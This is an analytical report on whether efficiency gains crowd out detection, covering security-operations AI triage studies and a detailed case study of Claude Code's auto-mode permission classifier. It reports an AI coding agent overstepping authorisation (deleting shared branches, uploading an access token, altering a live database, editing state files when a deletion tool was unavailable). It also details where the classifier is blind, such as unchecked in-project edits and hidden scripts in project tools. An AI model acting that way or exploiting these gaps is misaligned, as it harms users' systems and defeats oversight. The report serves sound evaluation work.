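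In Repenning and Sterman's account, performance depends on the hours people work and the capability of the process they use. Maintenance, training and improvement build capability, but slowly. If a manager demands more output, workers first give up breaks and then cut maintenance time. Output rises at once, because capability takes time to decline. A factory that skips maintenance has a "grace period" before its machines begin to fail. Once they do, output falls, the manager applies more pressure, and workers cut maintenance again. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the capability trap.

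Managers find it hard to learn from the results of pressing workers for more output because they cannot see everything the workers do. Suppose a manager asks each worker for the equivalent of six more hours of work a week. The workers find two hours by wasting less time and four by dropping training and improvement work. The manager sees a gain of six hours and concludes that the pressure worked, overestimating its real effect by a factor of three. Workers make this error worse by hiding their shortcuts.

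A security manager could misjudge an AI monitor in the same way. If each analyst saves six hours a week, two because triage is faster and four because nobody hunts for missed attacks any more, the manager may credit the monitor with all six. The error might also last longer than in a factory. Worn machines eventually reduce output, so the manager can see that something is wrong, but a team that stops hunting for missed attacks can keep closing alerts as quickly as before.

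Repenning and Sterman found that most organisations reward people who rescue a project at the last minute more than people who prevent the crisis. One project leader told them he had been promoted for such rescues. Over time, the rescuers become senior managers and promote others like themselves. In security, an analyst who stops an attack in progress is easier to reward than an engineer who improved a detection rule, because the engineer may have only a year with few incidents to show for the work.

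This evidence comes from interviews, company records and simulations, so it shows a plausible process but not how often or how strongly it operates. There were also exceptions, as leaders of successful programmes often reserved the time freed by productivity gains for further improvement. A security team could likewise reserve part of the time its monitor saves for finding misses. Throughput would then support detection, as it does when k is negative, but only because someone chose to use the time that way.

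### Buying a monitor of unknown quality

An organisation that buys its monitor faces the same problem as a customer. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of used cars to explain what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) applies the idea to security products.

Anderson imagines a market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average, $2,000. At that price the owners of good cars refuse to sell, so only bad cars are left and the price falls to $1,000. The good cars go unsold even though some people were willing to pay for them.

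Akerlof showed that the whole market can collapse if quality varies continuously. In his example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times its quality to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. Their average quality is 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. The same happens at every lower price, because each cut drives out the best remaining cars. No cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

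The argument also applies to vendors of AI monitors, who choose how much quality to build in. Suppose a vendor could add a second check that raises recall from 60% to 80% but doubles the cost and slows each decision. During a trial, a customer can see the higher price, the delay and any extra false alarms, but not the improvement in recall unless the trial includes attacks labelled in advance. A competitor that leaves out the second check will look better on everything the customer can compare, so vendors have little reason to include it.

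Independent testing can help, but only if the tester has the right incentives. Anderson points out that under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, the vendor pays the laboratory that evaluates its product. A laboratory that depends on vendors for income has a reason to be lenient. Under the earlier US scheme, the Orange Book, the party relying on the product evaluated it.

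Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues that sellers of security are as badly informed about what they sell as their customers are, and calls the result a "market for silver bullets". It cites a Forrester survey, commissioned by Microsoft and RSA, in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. The survey shows that customers judge their own protection poorly, but it is weak evidence of what vendors know.

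The vendor of an AI monitor can test it on a collection of labelled attacks and will usually know more about its recall than a customer does. Neither knows how well the monitor will catch new attacks in that customer's own systems. A disclosure rule would help if the vendor is hiding a poor test result, but a vendor that has never measured recall has nothing to disclose and cannot safely offer a guarantee.

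### What can offset the effect

The multitask model already includes professional norms as m, the value the team places on detection. People often do careful work that nobody rewards, and even with the bonus the factory workers made few of the mistakes they could have made. Stronger norms raise detection effort at every level of reward. But when throughput and detection are substitutes, a higher reward for throughput still reduces detection effort, however much the team cares. Each time b rises by 1, m has to rise by k to keep detection effort constant. Norms are therefore most likely to be enough when the throughput target is mild and analysts are free to spend time on a doubtful case. They also depend on feedback, which analysts rarely get about misses.

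Liability can give an organisation a financial reason to care about harms it would otherwise ignore. Anderson compares how different countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. Banks in these countries also differed in other ways, but the comparison supports Anderson's general point that problems are likely when the party able to protect a system does not bear the losses when it fails.

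Customers can complain about cash-machine fraud because it appears on their bank statements. Liability does little to prevent harms that nobody notices or can trace to a particular decision, such as copied data. If a missed attack costs customers $100,000 but they trace only one such attack in twenty to the organisation responsible, the organisation's expected bill is $5,000 per missed attack, which may be less than the cost of preventing it.

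Reputation also depends on someone eventually discovering how good the product is. Akerlof describes merchants who can recognise good cars and profit by guaranteeing them, and he notes that a certificate is useful only if its issuer is credible. A monitor vendor could build a similar reputation if customers regularly tested its recall and shared the results. Without such tests, a vendor may become known mainly for speed, low prices and few false alarms, and competition over reputation would then add to the pressure to neglect detection.

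Large losses can force an organisation to pay attention. Anderson writes that the European banks grew careless until "epidemics of fraud" ended their complacency. Those losses were repeated, and organisations learn much less reliably from a single rare disaster. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of a catastrophic miss, and a change to its monitor doubles that to 4%. A manager who stays three years has a 94% chance of seeing no catastrophe without the change and an 88% chance with it. Most managers who make the change will therefore see only the savings. Rare losses are more likely to influence decisions when companies share details of their incidents with each other and when investigators can establish that a monitor cleared the event that caused the damage.

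## What has happened in security operations centres?

For a typical alert, analysts in a security operations centre spend most of their time gathering evidence and only a small part of it deciding whether the event was a real intrusion. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine at a large university. When an alert names a suspicious internet address, an analyst looks it up in threat-intelligence services, searches the logs for the internal device that contacted it, and uses other databases to find the device's owner. The analyst copies each result into a report and then closes or escalates the ticket.

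An AI assistant can do most of this gathering, so it can save time even if analysts still make every decision. It may also change how many attacks they miss.

### What SOCs report to management

The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveys security operations centre (SOC) staff every year. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, reports answers from 444 practitioners, about 150 of whom completed the section on metrics. The most common metric was the number of incidents handled, which 70% reported. It has ranked first for ten years running, and organisations also use it more often than any other metric to set the SOC's budget. Crowley points out that a rising count could mean either that the SOC is improving or attacks are increasing.

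A separate SANS survey asked which measures teams use to judge their own performance. Lemon (2025), in *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey*, gives these results from roughly 300 respondents:

| Measure | Share of respondents whose team tracks it |
|---|---|
| Number of incidents detected | 64% |
| Average time to respond | 62% |
| Number of incidents resolved | 59% |
| Average time to detect | 56% |
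| False-positive rate | 43% |
| Average time to close | 41% |
| Other | 1% |
| None | 16% |

The survey's list did not include missed attacks, so the results do not show what share of teams track them. Only 1% of respondents chose "other", which suggests that the share is small, although people often ignore that option.

The nearest measure in the survey is detection coverage, which 57% of respondents assess. Most of them compare their detection rules with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, to see which techniques they could detect. This can reveal attacks that would raise no alert, but not attacks that raised an alert which someone then closed.

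False alarms get more attention. In Lemon's survey, 73% named them as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% a year earlier. However, SANS and Anvilogic's *The State of Detection Engineering Report 2026* (2026), a survey of 307 practitioners, found that although 59% of teams track false-positive rates, only 14% make reducing them a priority. The crowding-out claim holds only if managers act on the figures they have, and here most apparently did not.

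AI has spread quickly among these teams. In Crowley's 2026 survey, 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. Crowley advises SOCs that are new to AI to choose tools that address known gaps and to "measure results against existing metrics". If those metrics are mainly counts and times, an AI tool could do well on them while wrongly closing alerts about real attacks.

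Adding a new metric also takes staff time. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports that 69% of SOCs compiled their metrics entirely or mostly by hand. The survey covered 457 teams, according to Dropzone AI's *Download the 2025 SANS SOC Survey Report* (2025), and the typical SOC had about ten full-time staff.

### Studies of time saved

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) studies Microsoft Security Copilot, an AI assistant that summarises incidents and suggests responses. All three authors worked for Microsoft. The paper compares 89 organisations that had adopted Copilot with 88 similar organisations that had not, using records of 95,522 incidents from March to August 2024.

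Three months after adoption, incidents took 30.13% less time to resolve than in the comparison group. The differences in the first two months were not statistically significant, and the difference in the third was only just significant (p = 0.0487). Bono and colleagues acknowledge that adopters might have hired more analysts or bought other software at the same time, so Copilot may not have caused the whole improvement. Still, the result is close to the 23% reduction in task time that they cite from an earlier laboratory experiment with the same product.

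In the live study, the researchers measured the time between an analyst opening an incident and someone marking it resolved, and they kept only incidents that took less than 12 hours. They did not measure missed attacks. The result therefore leaves out incidents that nobody opened and counts wrongly dismissed attacks as resolved.

Banstola and colleagues studied a single SOC much more closely. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts for about 14 months and built an AI companion that gathers evidence, suggests a verdict and drafts the report. Six experienced analysts then used it on 108 tickets between April and July 2026. The researchers estimate that it saved the heaviest users 30–50% of their time on each ticket. This figure is approximate because it compares measured times with the analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes by hand, and because the analysts chose which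 tickets to give the companion.

This study did not measure misses either, but its counts show how analysts responded to each kind of verdict:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst filed as harmless | Analyst filed as uncertain | Analyst filed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, making 34 of them less suspicious. They accepted every "harmless" verdict. Many of these decisions were probably right. For example, 15 of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as harmless involved a tunnelling service that students on a university network commonly use. But nobody independently rechecked the 71 tickets that analysts closed as harmless. Banstola and colleagues note that the companion's reasoning influenced the analysts, so their agreement is not evidence that the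 companion was accurate.

An AI tool can also contribute to a missed attack without giving a wrong verdict. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and others, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by AI often left out critical details. An analyst who relied on such a summary might dismiss an attack they would have spotted in the full logs.

### A controlled trial that counted misses

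*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) did measure misses. It tested another Microsoft product, an AI agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. Experts first reviewed 93 real emails and found that 11 were malicious. Bono then asked 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft to sort 25 emails each, with pay that depended on both speed and accuracy.

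One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it judged malicious at the front of the queue. A third group received the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had chosen the order.

The agent made no errors on the original 93 emails, so Bono added some. He gave several malicious emails a false verdict of "not malicious" with a plausible explanation, and some harmless emails a false verdict of "malicious". Each analyst's queue then matched an agent with 80% recall and 80% precision, close to what Microsoft had measured on large samples.

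In the commercial product, the agent closes the emails it judges harmless, and analysts read only the rest. Bono used the trial's results to calculate how well this arrangement would work:

| | Analysts without AI | With an agent that makes no errors | With an agent at 80% recall and precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| Precision | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Malicious emails caught per minute of analysts' time | 1× | 6.5× | 5.0× |

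With an agent that made no errors, recall rose significantly. It stayed below 100% because analysts overruled some correct verdicts of "malicious". With the 80% agent, recall was nine percentage points lower than without AI, or four points lower after Bono adjusted for analysts' experience. He found no statistically significant change and concluded that the productivity gains had not reduced protection.

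The trial was too small to support that conclusion. Bono had asked whether recall would stay within about three percentage points of the level without AI. His published p-value of 0.497 implies that the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 8.

Analysts also became less careful when the agent wrongly cleared an email. They missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had judged "not malicious", while analysts without AI missed 17% of them. Bono takes this as a reason to let the agent automatically close emails it judges "not malicious", since people who mostly agree with it add little. However, analysts who saw the false verdict still caught 54% of these malicious emails, and they would see none of them if the agent closed them automatically.

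Out of 100 malicious emails, an agent with 80% recall flags 80, and analysts confirm about 70 of those. If the analysts also read the 20 that the agent cleared, they would catch about 11 more. This would raise overall recall from about 70% to 81%, roughly the same as without AI.

Reading every email would remove most of the time saving. Analysts who read the whole queue with the agent's verdicts took 51 seconds per email, compared with 57 seconds without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bono attributes about four-fifths of the productivity gain to closing emails automatically. Automatic closing also stops analysts from catching the agent's misses.

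Microsoft expected the agent to improve after this trial, and higher recall would reduce the harm from automatic closure. A customer would still need to know the new recall to judge the trade-off.

### Alerts that nobody opened

The trial compared AI with analysts who read every email, but in a busy SOC without AI, some alerts may go unread. An unread alert can be a missed attack, just like one that a monitor wrongly clears, so faster triage could raise recall even if the AI makes many mistakes.

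Good data on unopened alerts are scarce. Bono, Grana and Xu cite a 2023 estimate from Vectra AI, a security vendor, that as many as 67% of security incidents go unresolved. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI-led security centres warned over missed threats*, reports that another vendor, Secure.com, cites estimates that up to 40% of alerts go uninvestigated. Vendors benefit when the backlog looks large, and the two figures aren't comparable because one covers incidents and the other covers alerts. Neither shows how many of the neglected alerts were real attacks.

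That missing number decides the comparison. For illustration, assume that analysts catch 79% of the attacks in the alerts they open, as they did without AI in Bono's trial. Their overall recall then depends on the share of attacks that are among those alerts:

| Share of attacks among the opened alerts | Overall recall without AI |
|---|---|
| 60% | 47% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 89% | 70% |
| 95% | 75% |

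Bono's more cautious figures imply that if an AI agent examined every alert and analysts read only those it flagged, they would together catch 70% of attacks. This is more than unaided analysts would catch, unless the alerts those analysts opened contained at least 89% of the attacks. The arrangement would catch far more attacks than unaided analysts who opened 60% of alerts at random, but fewer if they opened the most serious 60% and those contained 95% of the attacks.

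Teams may not be able to rank alerts so well. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on investigations by Google's incident-response business, describes criminal groups that break in with low-grade malware and hand over access to another group, often for a ransomware attack. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant therefore advises teams to treat routine malware alerts as a high priority. A small team may need automation to follow that advice.

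Human analysts are not very accurate even when they do examine an alert. In Bono's trial, those without AI missed about a fifth of the malicious emails, and more than half of the emails they called malicious were harmless. Bono did not vary the workload, so the trial does not show how much worse analysts become with hundreds of alerts waiting. Analysts who saw the AI agent's verdicts spent 53% more time on each malicious email, which suggests that AI can direct attention to the right cases. This is the complementary effect in the multitask model, where easing one task improves another.

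How many more attacks the team catches also depends on what was limiting it. If analysts never finish the queue, catching five times as many malicious emails per minute means finding attacks that would otherwise be left unread. If they already read everything, the agent mainly saves them time, and the share of attacks caught depends on how many the agent wrongly closes.

Bono found that analysts with less than a year's experience had recall 8–9 percentage points higher than others, probably because junior staff sort these emails every day. If so, analysts who hand this work to an AI could gradually get worse at checking the AI's work.

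### What outsiders and attackers reveal

Investigators eventually learn about some misses in other ways. If the victim first heard about an intrusion from the police, another company or the attacker, its own monitoring had probably failed to catch it. Another sign is dwell time, the number of days an attacker spends in a network before anyone discovers the intrusion.

Mandiant publishes both figures each year from the intrusions it investigates:

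| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Victim found the intrusion itself | 43% | 52% |
| An outside organisation reported it | 43% | 34% |
| The attacker announced it | 14% | 14% |
| Median dwell time | 11 days | 14 days |

Victims found more of the intrusions themselves, but attackers stayed hidden for longer. Mandiant reports that median dwell time, the time an attacker stays hidden, fell from 16 days in 2022 to 10 in 2023, then rose in 2024 for the first time since its reports began in 2010. Victims who found intrusions themselves did not become slower, taking a median of 10 days in 2024, according to Google Cloud, and about nine in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

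Neither change can be attributed to AI triage, because the headline figures do not separate victims that used AI from those that did not, and the mix of attacks also changed. Espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups Mandiant observed. Mandiant attributes the longer dwell time mainly to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days. A larger share of such cases would raise the overall median even if defenders found every type of attack as quickly as before.

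Many of these attackers also avoid the systems that generate alerts. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes espionage groups that hide in routers and remote-access devices, which usually cannot run standard security software, so missing these groups is a failure of coverage rather than triage.

Dwell time is also a poor measure of misses. Like any time to detect, it leaves out intrusions that nobody has found, and a team that improves its searches may raise the median by finding a break-in from last year. Ransomware lowers the median because attackers who want payment announce themselves. They were the first to reveal the intrusion in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases in 2025. A short dwell time may therefore mean only that the attackers worked quickly.

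Mandiant's clients are not typical, either, because their intrusions were serious enough to call in investigators. In an earlier survey, Crowley's *SANS SOC Survey*, more than 75% of 327 respondents said they had detected incidents before anyone outside notified them. That is far above Mandiant's figure, perhaps because those respondents also counted minor incidents.

Even after an organisation discovers an intrusion, it may not be able to tell whether a monitor made a mistake. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers hidden access, lasted an average of 393 days before discovery. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find the intruder, they may have deleted the record of any early alert and of the decision to close it.

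### Did AI make misses more frequent?

SOC practice fits the claim that misses usually go unmeasured. Teams commonly report detected incidents, time and false alarms, and both studies of AI in working SOCs measured time but did not check for missed attacks.

There is much less evidence that adopting AI has made misses more frequent. Bono's trial is the only direct test among these studies, and its result depends on how accurate the agent is. It also shows that closing alerts automatically can save time but reduce recall. However, the trial covers only one task outside a working SOC and leaves out alerts that would otherwise go unopened but that AI might catch.

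These studies also do not document a SOC that accepted more misses because its efficiency figures looked good. The use of incident counts to set budgets shows that such figures influence management, but not that the figures changed how anyone configured a monitor.

A study could test for both effects by comparing similar SOCs with and without AI triage, or the same SOC before and after adopting it. The researchers would need to simulate attacks and count an attack as missed whether the AI closed the alert, an analyst dismissed it or nobody opened it.

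## What did Claude Code's automatic approvals gain and lose?

Auto mode is a monitor that approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic has published figures for both the interruptions auto mode saves and the dangerous actions it misses.

### Why Anthropic replaced approval prompts

Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, "approval fatigue" appeared within weeks, as users who saw more prompts paid less attention to each one. Users accepted 93% of the prompts. Users who wanted fewer prompts could confine the agent to a sandbox, which needed new configuration for each new capability, or turn the prompts off and have no protection.

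Users may have been paying attention even though they approved 93% of prompts. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, an attentive user who objected only to danger would approve 99.9% of prompts. Finding out whether users are attentive requires showing them a dangerous action and seeing whether they stop it, which Anthropic later did.

According to Anthropic's internal incident log, Claude has deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. Anthropic calls such actions overeager, meaning that the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

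### How the two stages work

Auto mode lets Claude Code read and search files without review. It also lets Claude Code edit files inside the project without review, because the user can inspect those edits later. It sends most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, to a classifier, a language model that decides whether the user authorised the action.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they might persuade the classifier to approve something dangerous, and withholds tool outputs because they might contain an attacker's instructions.

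In the first stage, the classifier quickly answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. This stage is meant to catch as many dangerous actions as possible with little computation. If it flags an action, the classifier reasons about it before deciding in a second stage. The second stage is meant to release harmless actions that the first stopped by mistake, but it can also mistakenly release dangerous ones. It never receives the actions that the first stage cleared, so it can't catch anything the first stage missed.

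In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for the two together:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Claude Code at Anthropic | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

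By these figures, the second stage released about 95% of the harmless actions and about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had flagged.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review), and the agent might then overwrite the code's shared history, which the user never mentioned. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix "that doesn't cost more than it gains".

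### The trade over 10,000 actions

Suppose the classifier checks 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and its error rates match those for real actions.

| | First stage alone | Both stages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 849 | 40 | −809 |
| Dangerous actions missed, on average | 0.66 | 1.7 | +1.04 |

The second stage therefore prevents about 780 false blocks for each extra miss. A false block usually leads to one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the refusal and looks for another way to do the job. If each retry takes a minute, the second stage saves about 13 hours of the agent's time per extra miss. That saving outweighs the harm if the missed action overwrites a scratch file, but it is far too small to justify the loss of a customer database.

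The trade-off also depends on the share of actions that are dangerous, which Anthropic did not publish. If that share were one in 10,000 instead of ten in 10,000, the second stage would prevent about 7,800 false blocks for each additional dangerous action it missed.

False blocks also matter because auto mode hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A session would reach 20 false blocks after about 235 harmless actions at a false-positive rate of 8.5%, and after about 5,000 at 0.4%. Without the second stage, an agent on a long task would soon need the user's help again.

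The false-block rate is measured more precisely than the miss rate. Its 95% confidence interval is about 0.3% to 0.5%. If the classifier missed 9 of the 52 overeager actions, the interval for its miss rate is about 9% to 30%, so in the example both stages together could miss from 0.9 to 3 of the 10 dangerous actions.

Even the 9 is an inference, because Anthropic published percentages and not counts. 6.6% of 52 is 3.4 actions, which is not a whole number, so that figure may be an average over several runs. The rise from 6.6% to 17% comes from only five or six actions.

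The way Anthropic collected the 52 actions could also make its miss rates too low. Each came from a session in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. Selective verification biases estimates of medical tests' accuracy in the same way. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these same actions, so the miss rate on new ones may be higher than 6.6%. The synthetic cases give a narrower interval, about 4% to 7% for both stages, but they cover only data theft.

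### The decision to make auto mode the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from August 14, new sessions on its main individual and team plans would start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, current versions start interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code in auto mode on every plan.

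Efficiency was part of the case for the change. Anthropic reported that, among its business customers, people who used auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests. This was not an experiment, so the people who adopted auto mode may already have been more productive. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure code quality.

Anthropic also compared auto mode with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once in each session, a prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic then checked how auto mode judged the same commands.

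| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. Using both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the 937 auto mode stopped alone. Fatigue seems to explain part of the testers' poor result, since they blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

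The testers had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk, so they may have been less careful. But other evidence also suggests that developers neglect these prompts. By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, yet they rejected 39% of the plans Claude asked them to approve. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found a similar pattern without relying on Anthropic's data. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents did this more often than those who knew of none. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but developers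 had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. It also leaves out all sessions that were not flagged.

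Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, also tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Trajectory Labs, another testing company, tried to hijack Claude with instructions hidden in material that Claude read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But this is little evidence of how well the classifier works, because on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same Claude models with the checks switched off.

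### What this case means for the crowding-out claim

Compared with the testers, auto mode had far fewer interruptions and let far fewer dangerous actions through. If efficiency simply crowded out safety, more dangerous actions should have got through. The manual prompts took up people's time without making them check very much, so Anthropic could remove most of the interruptions and still improve recall. In the multitask model's terms, throughput and detection were complements here.

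The second stage traded recall for speed, but this was not crowding out as the claim defines it, because Anthropic could count what it was losing. It had estimated the extra misses, published the estimate and called the resulting 17% "the honest number". It then paid for more tests of recall and used the results to improve the classifier. A company that disliked the trade could read the figures and keep manual approval.

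The change may still leave some users worse off. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and in August it still recommended personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. On the March figures, a reviewer who catches more than 83% of overeager actions would do better than the classifier. The experiment suggests that such reviewers are rare, but the default applies to them too.

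Greater use could also offset a lower miss rate, because people leave agents running for longer when they don't have to answer prompts. At the rates in the experiment, the agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions for auto mode to let through as many as the testers would have. That margin would be much narrower for the kinds of action that auto mode is worse at catching.

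The companies that use auto mode also know less about its misses than Anthropic does. Gusto, a payroll company, found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false blocks alone would produce a block in about 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 checked actions. Gusto's figure therefore can't be used to tell whether the classifier catches most of the actions it should block or almost none of them.

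Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also noted that it let through 11% of dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation.

### An independent test with an 81% miss rate

An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), had already produced a much worse result. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. They deliberately left some requests vague about which items the agent could touch or how much it could change. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared each with what the user was supposed to have authorised.

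Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that overstepped, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 87%. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Overstepping actions | Let through | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to project files, which skip the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Actions that the classifier checked | 91 | 64 | 70% |
| Total | 142 | 115 | 81% |

Part of the problem was that auto mode treats edits inside a project as low-risk and doesn't send them to the classifier. But the agent could sometimes do the same damage with an edit as with a command. When the usual tool for deleting old files was unavailable, Claude Code often edited the files that recorded the system's state instead. The miss rate on these clean-up tasks was 93%.

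The classifier also did badly on the actions it checked, missing 70% of those that overstepped and blocking 32% of those that were allowed. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to "a fundamentally different workload rather than a contradiction".

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, later ran the same 128 requests on a newer version of Claude Code. They counted only actions that reached the classifier, which missed 13 of the 24 that overstepped (54%) and blocked 19 of the 52 that did not (37%). Twenty-four actions are too few to establish that the miss rate improved from the earlier 70%. When they submitted the same 24 actions to the same classifier model twice more, it missed 10 one time and 16 the other.

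Yang and colleagues also found why the requests were so hard. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old files belonging to a range of work tickets. The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but that limit isn't in the request. Across the three coding agents tested, 132 of the 143 overstepping actions broke rules that were in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. A human reviewer who didn't already know those rules would have had to guess too.

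The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of allowed actions it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. When Claude Code reran the whole tasks with the rules stated, it attempted no overstepping actions, and the share of tasks that ended as intended rose from 25% to 94%. Clear instructions therefore improved both safety and efficiency. However, they had taken the rules from the answer key, and a real user might forget a rule or get it wrong.

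A stronger model did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues replaced the classifier's usual model with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, which would look like a large improvement to anyone who checked only the miss rate. But Opus 5.5 had refused every second-stage request, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 allowed actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

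### How the miss rate can be 11%, 17% and 81%

The three figures measure different things, because the miss rate depends on the mix of test cases and on which actions count.

| Test | Dangerous actions tested | Includes actions that skip the classifier? | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with testers | Clearly dangerous commands, swapped into a prompt | No | 11% |
| Anthropic's overeager actions | Real actions that someone refused or flagged | No sign that it does | 17% |
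| Ji and colleagues | Actions that went beyond a vague request | Yes | 81% |

A clearly dangerous command unrelated to the user's task is relatively easy to recognise. An overeager action is harder because it usually serves the user's goal, so the classifier has to judge how far the user's permission extends. In the test by Ji and colleagues, the requests often left out the rule that made an action wrong. Their figure also includes the unchecked edits, and excluding these lowers it from 81% to 70%. Anthropic changed the classifier between March and August, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

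The false-positive rate varies just as much. It was 0.4% in Anthropic's ordinary traffic, where most actions are routine, but 32% among the checked actions in the test by Ji and colleagues. The narrow interval around 0.4% therefore applies to work like that of Anthropic's employees. A team that often gives its agents vague maintenance jobs should expect many more false blocks.

Neither 11% nor 81% is the miss rate for Claude Code users in general. Estimating that rate would require knowing how often agents attempt each kind of dangerous action in real use. The two lower figures are probably the better guide for a team whose agents mostly write code inside a sandbox. A team that lets agents clean up shared systems on brief instructions has more reason to worry about the 81%.

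Other dangers fall outside all three tests. A familiar command can run a harmful script already in the project, and the text of the command gives no sign of it. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid code in ordinary project tools to delete or overwrite protected files. Across six existing safety systems, harm occurred in 35% to 94% of the tasks. Auto mode was one of the six, although the researchers ran it with another company's model as the classifier.

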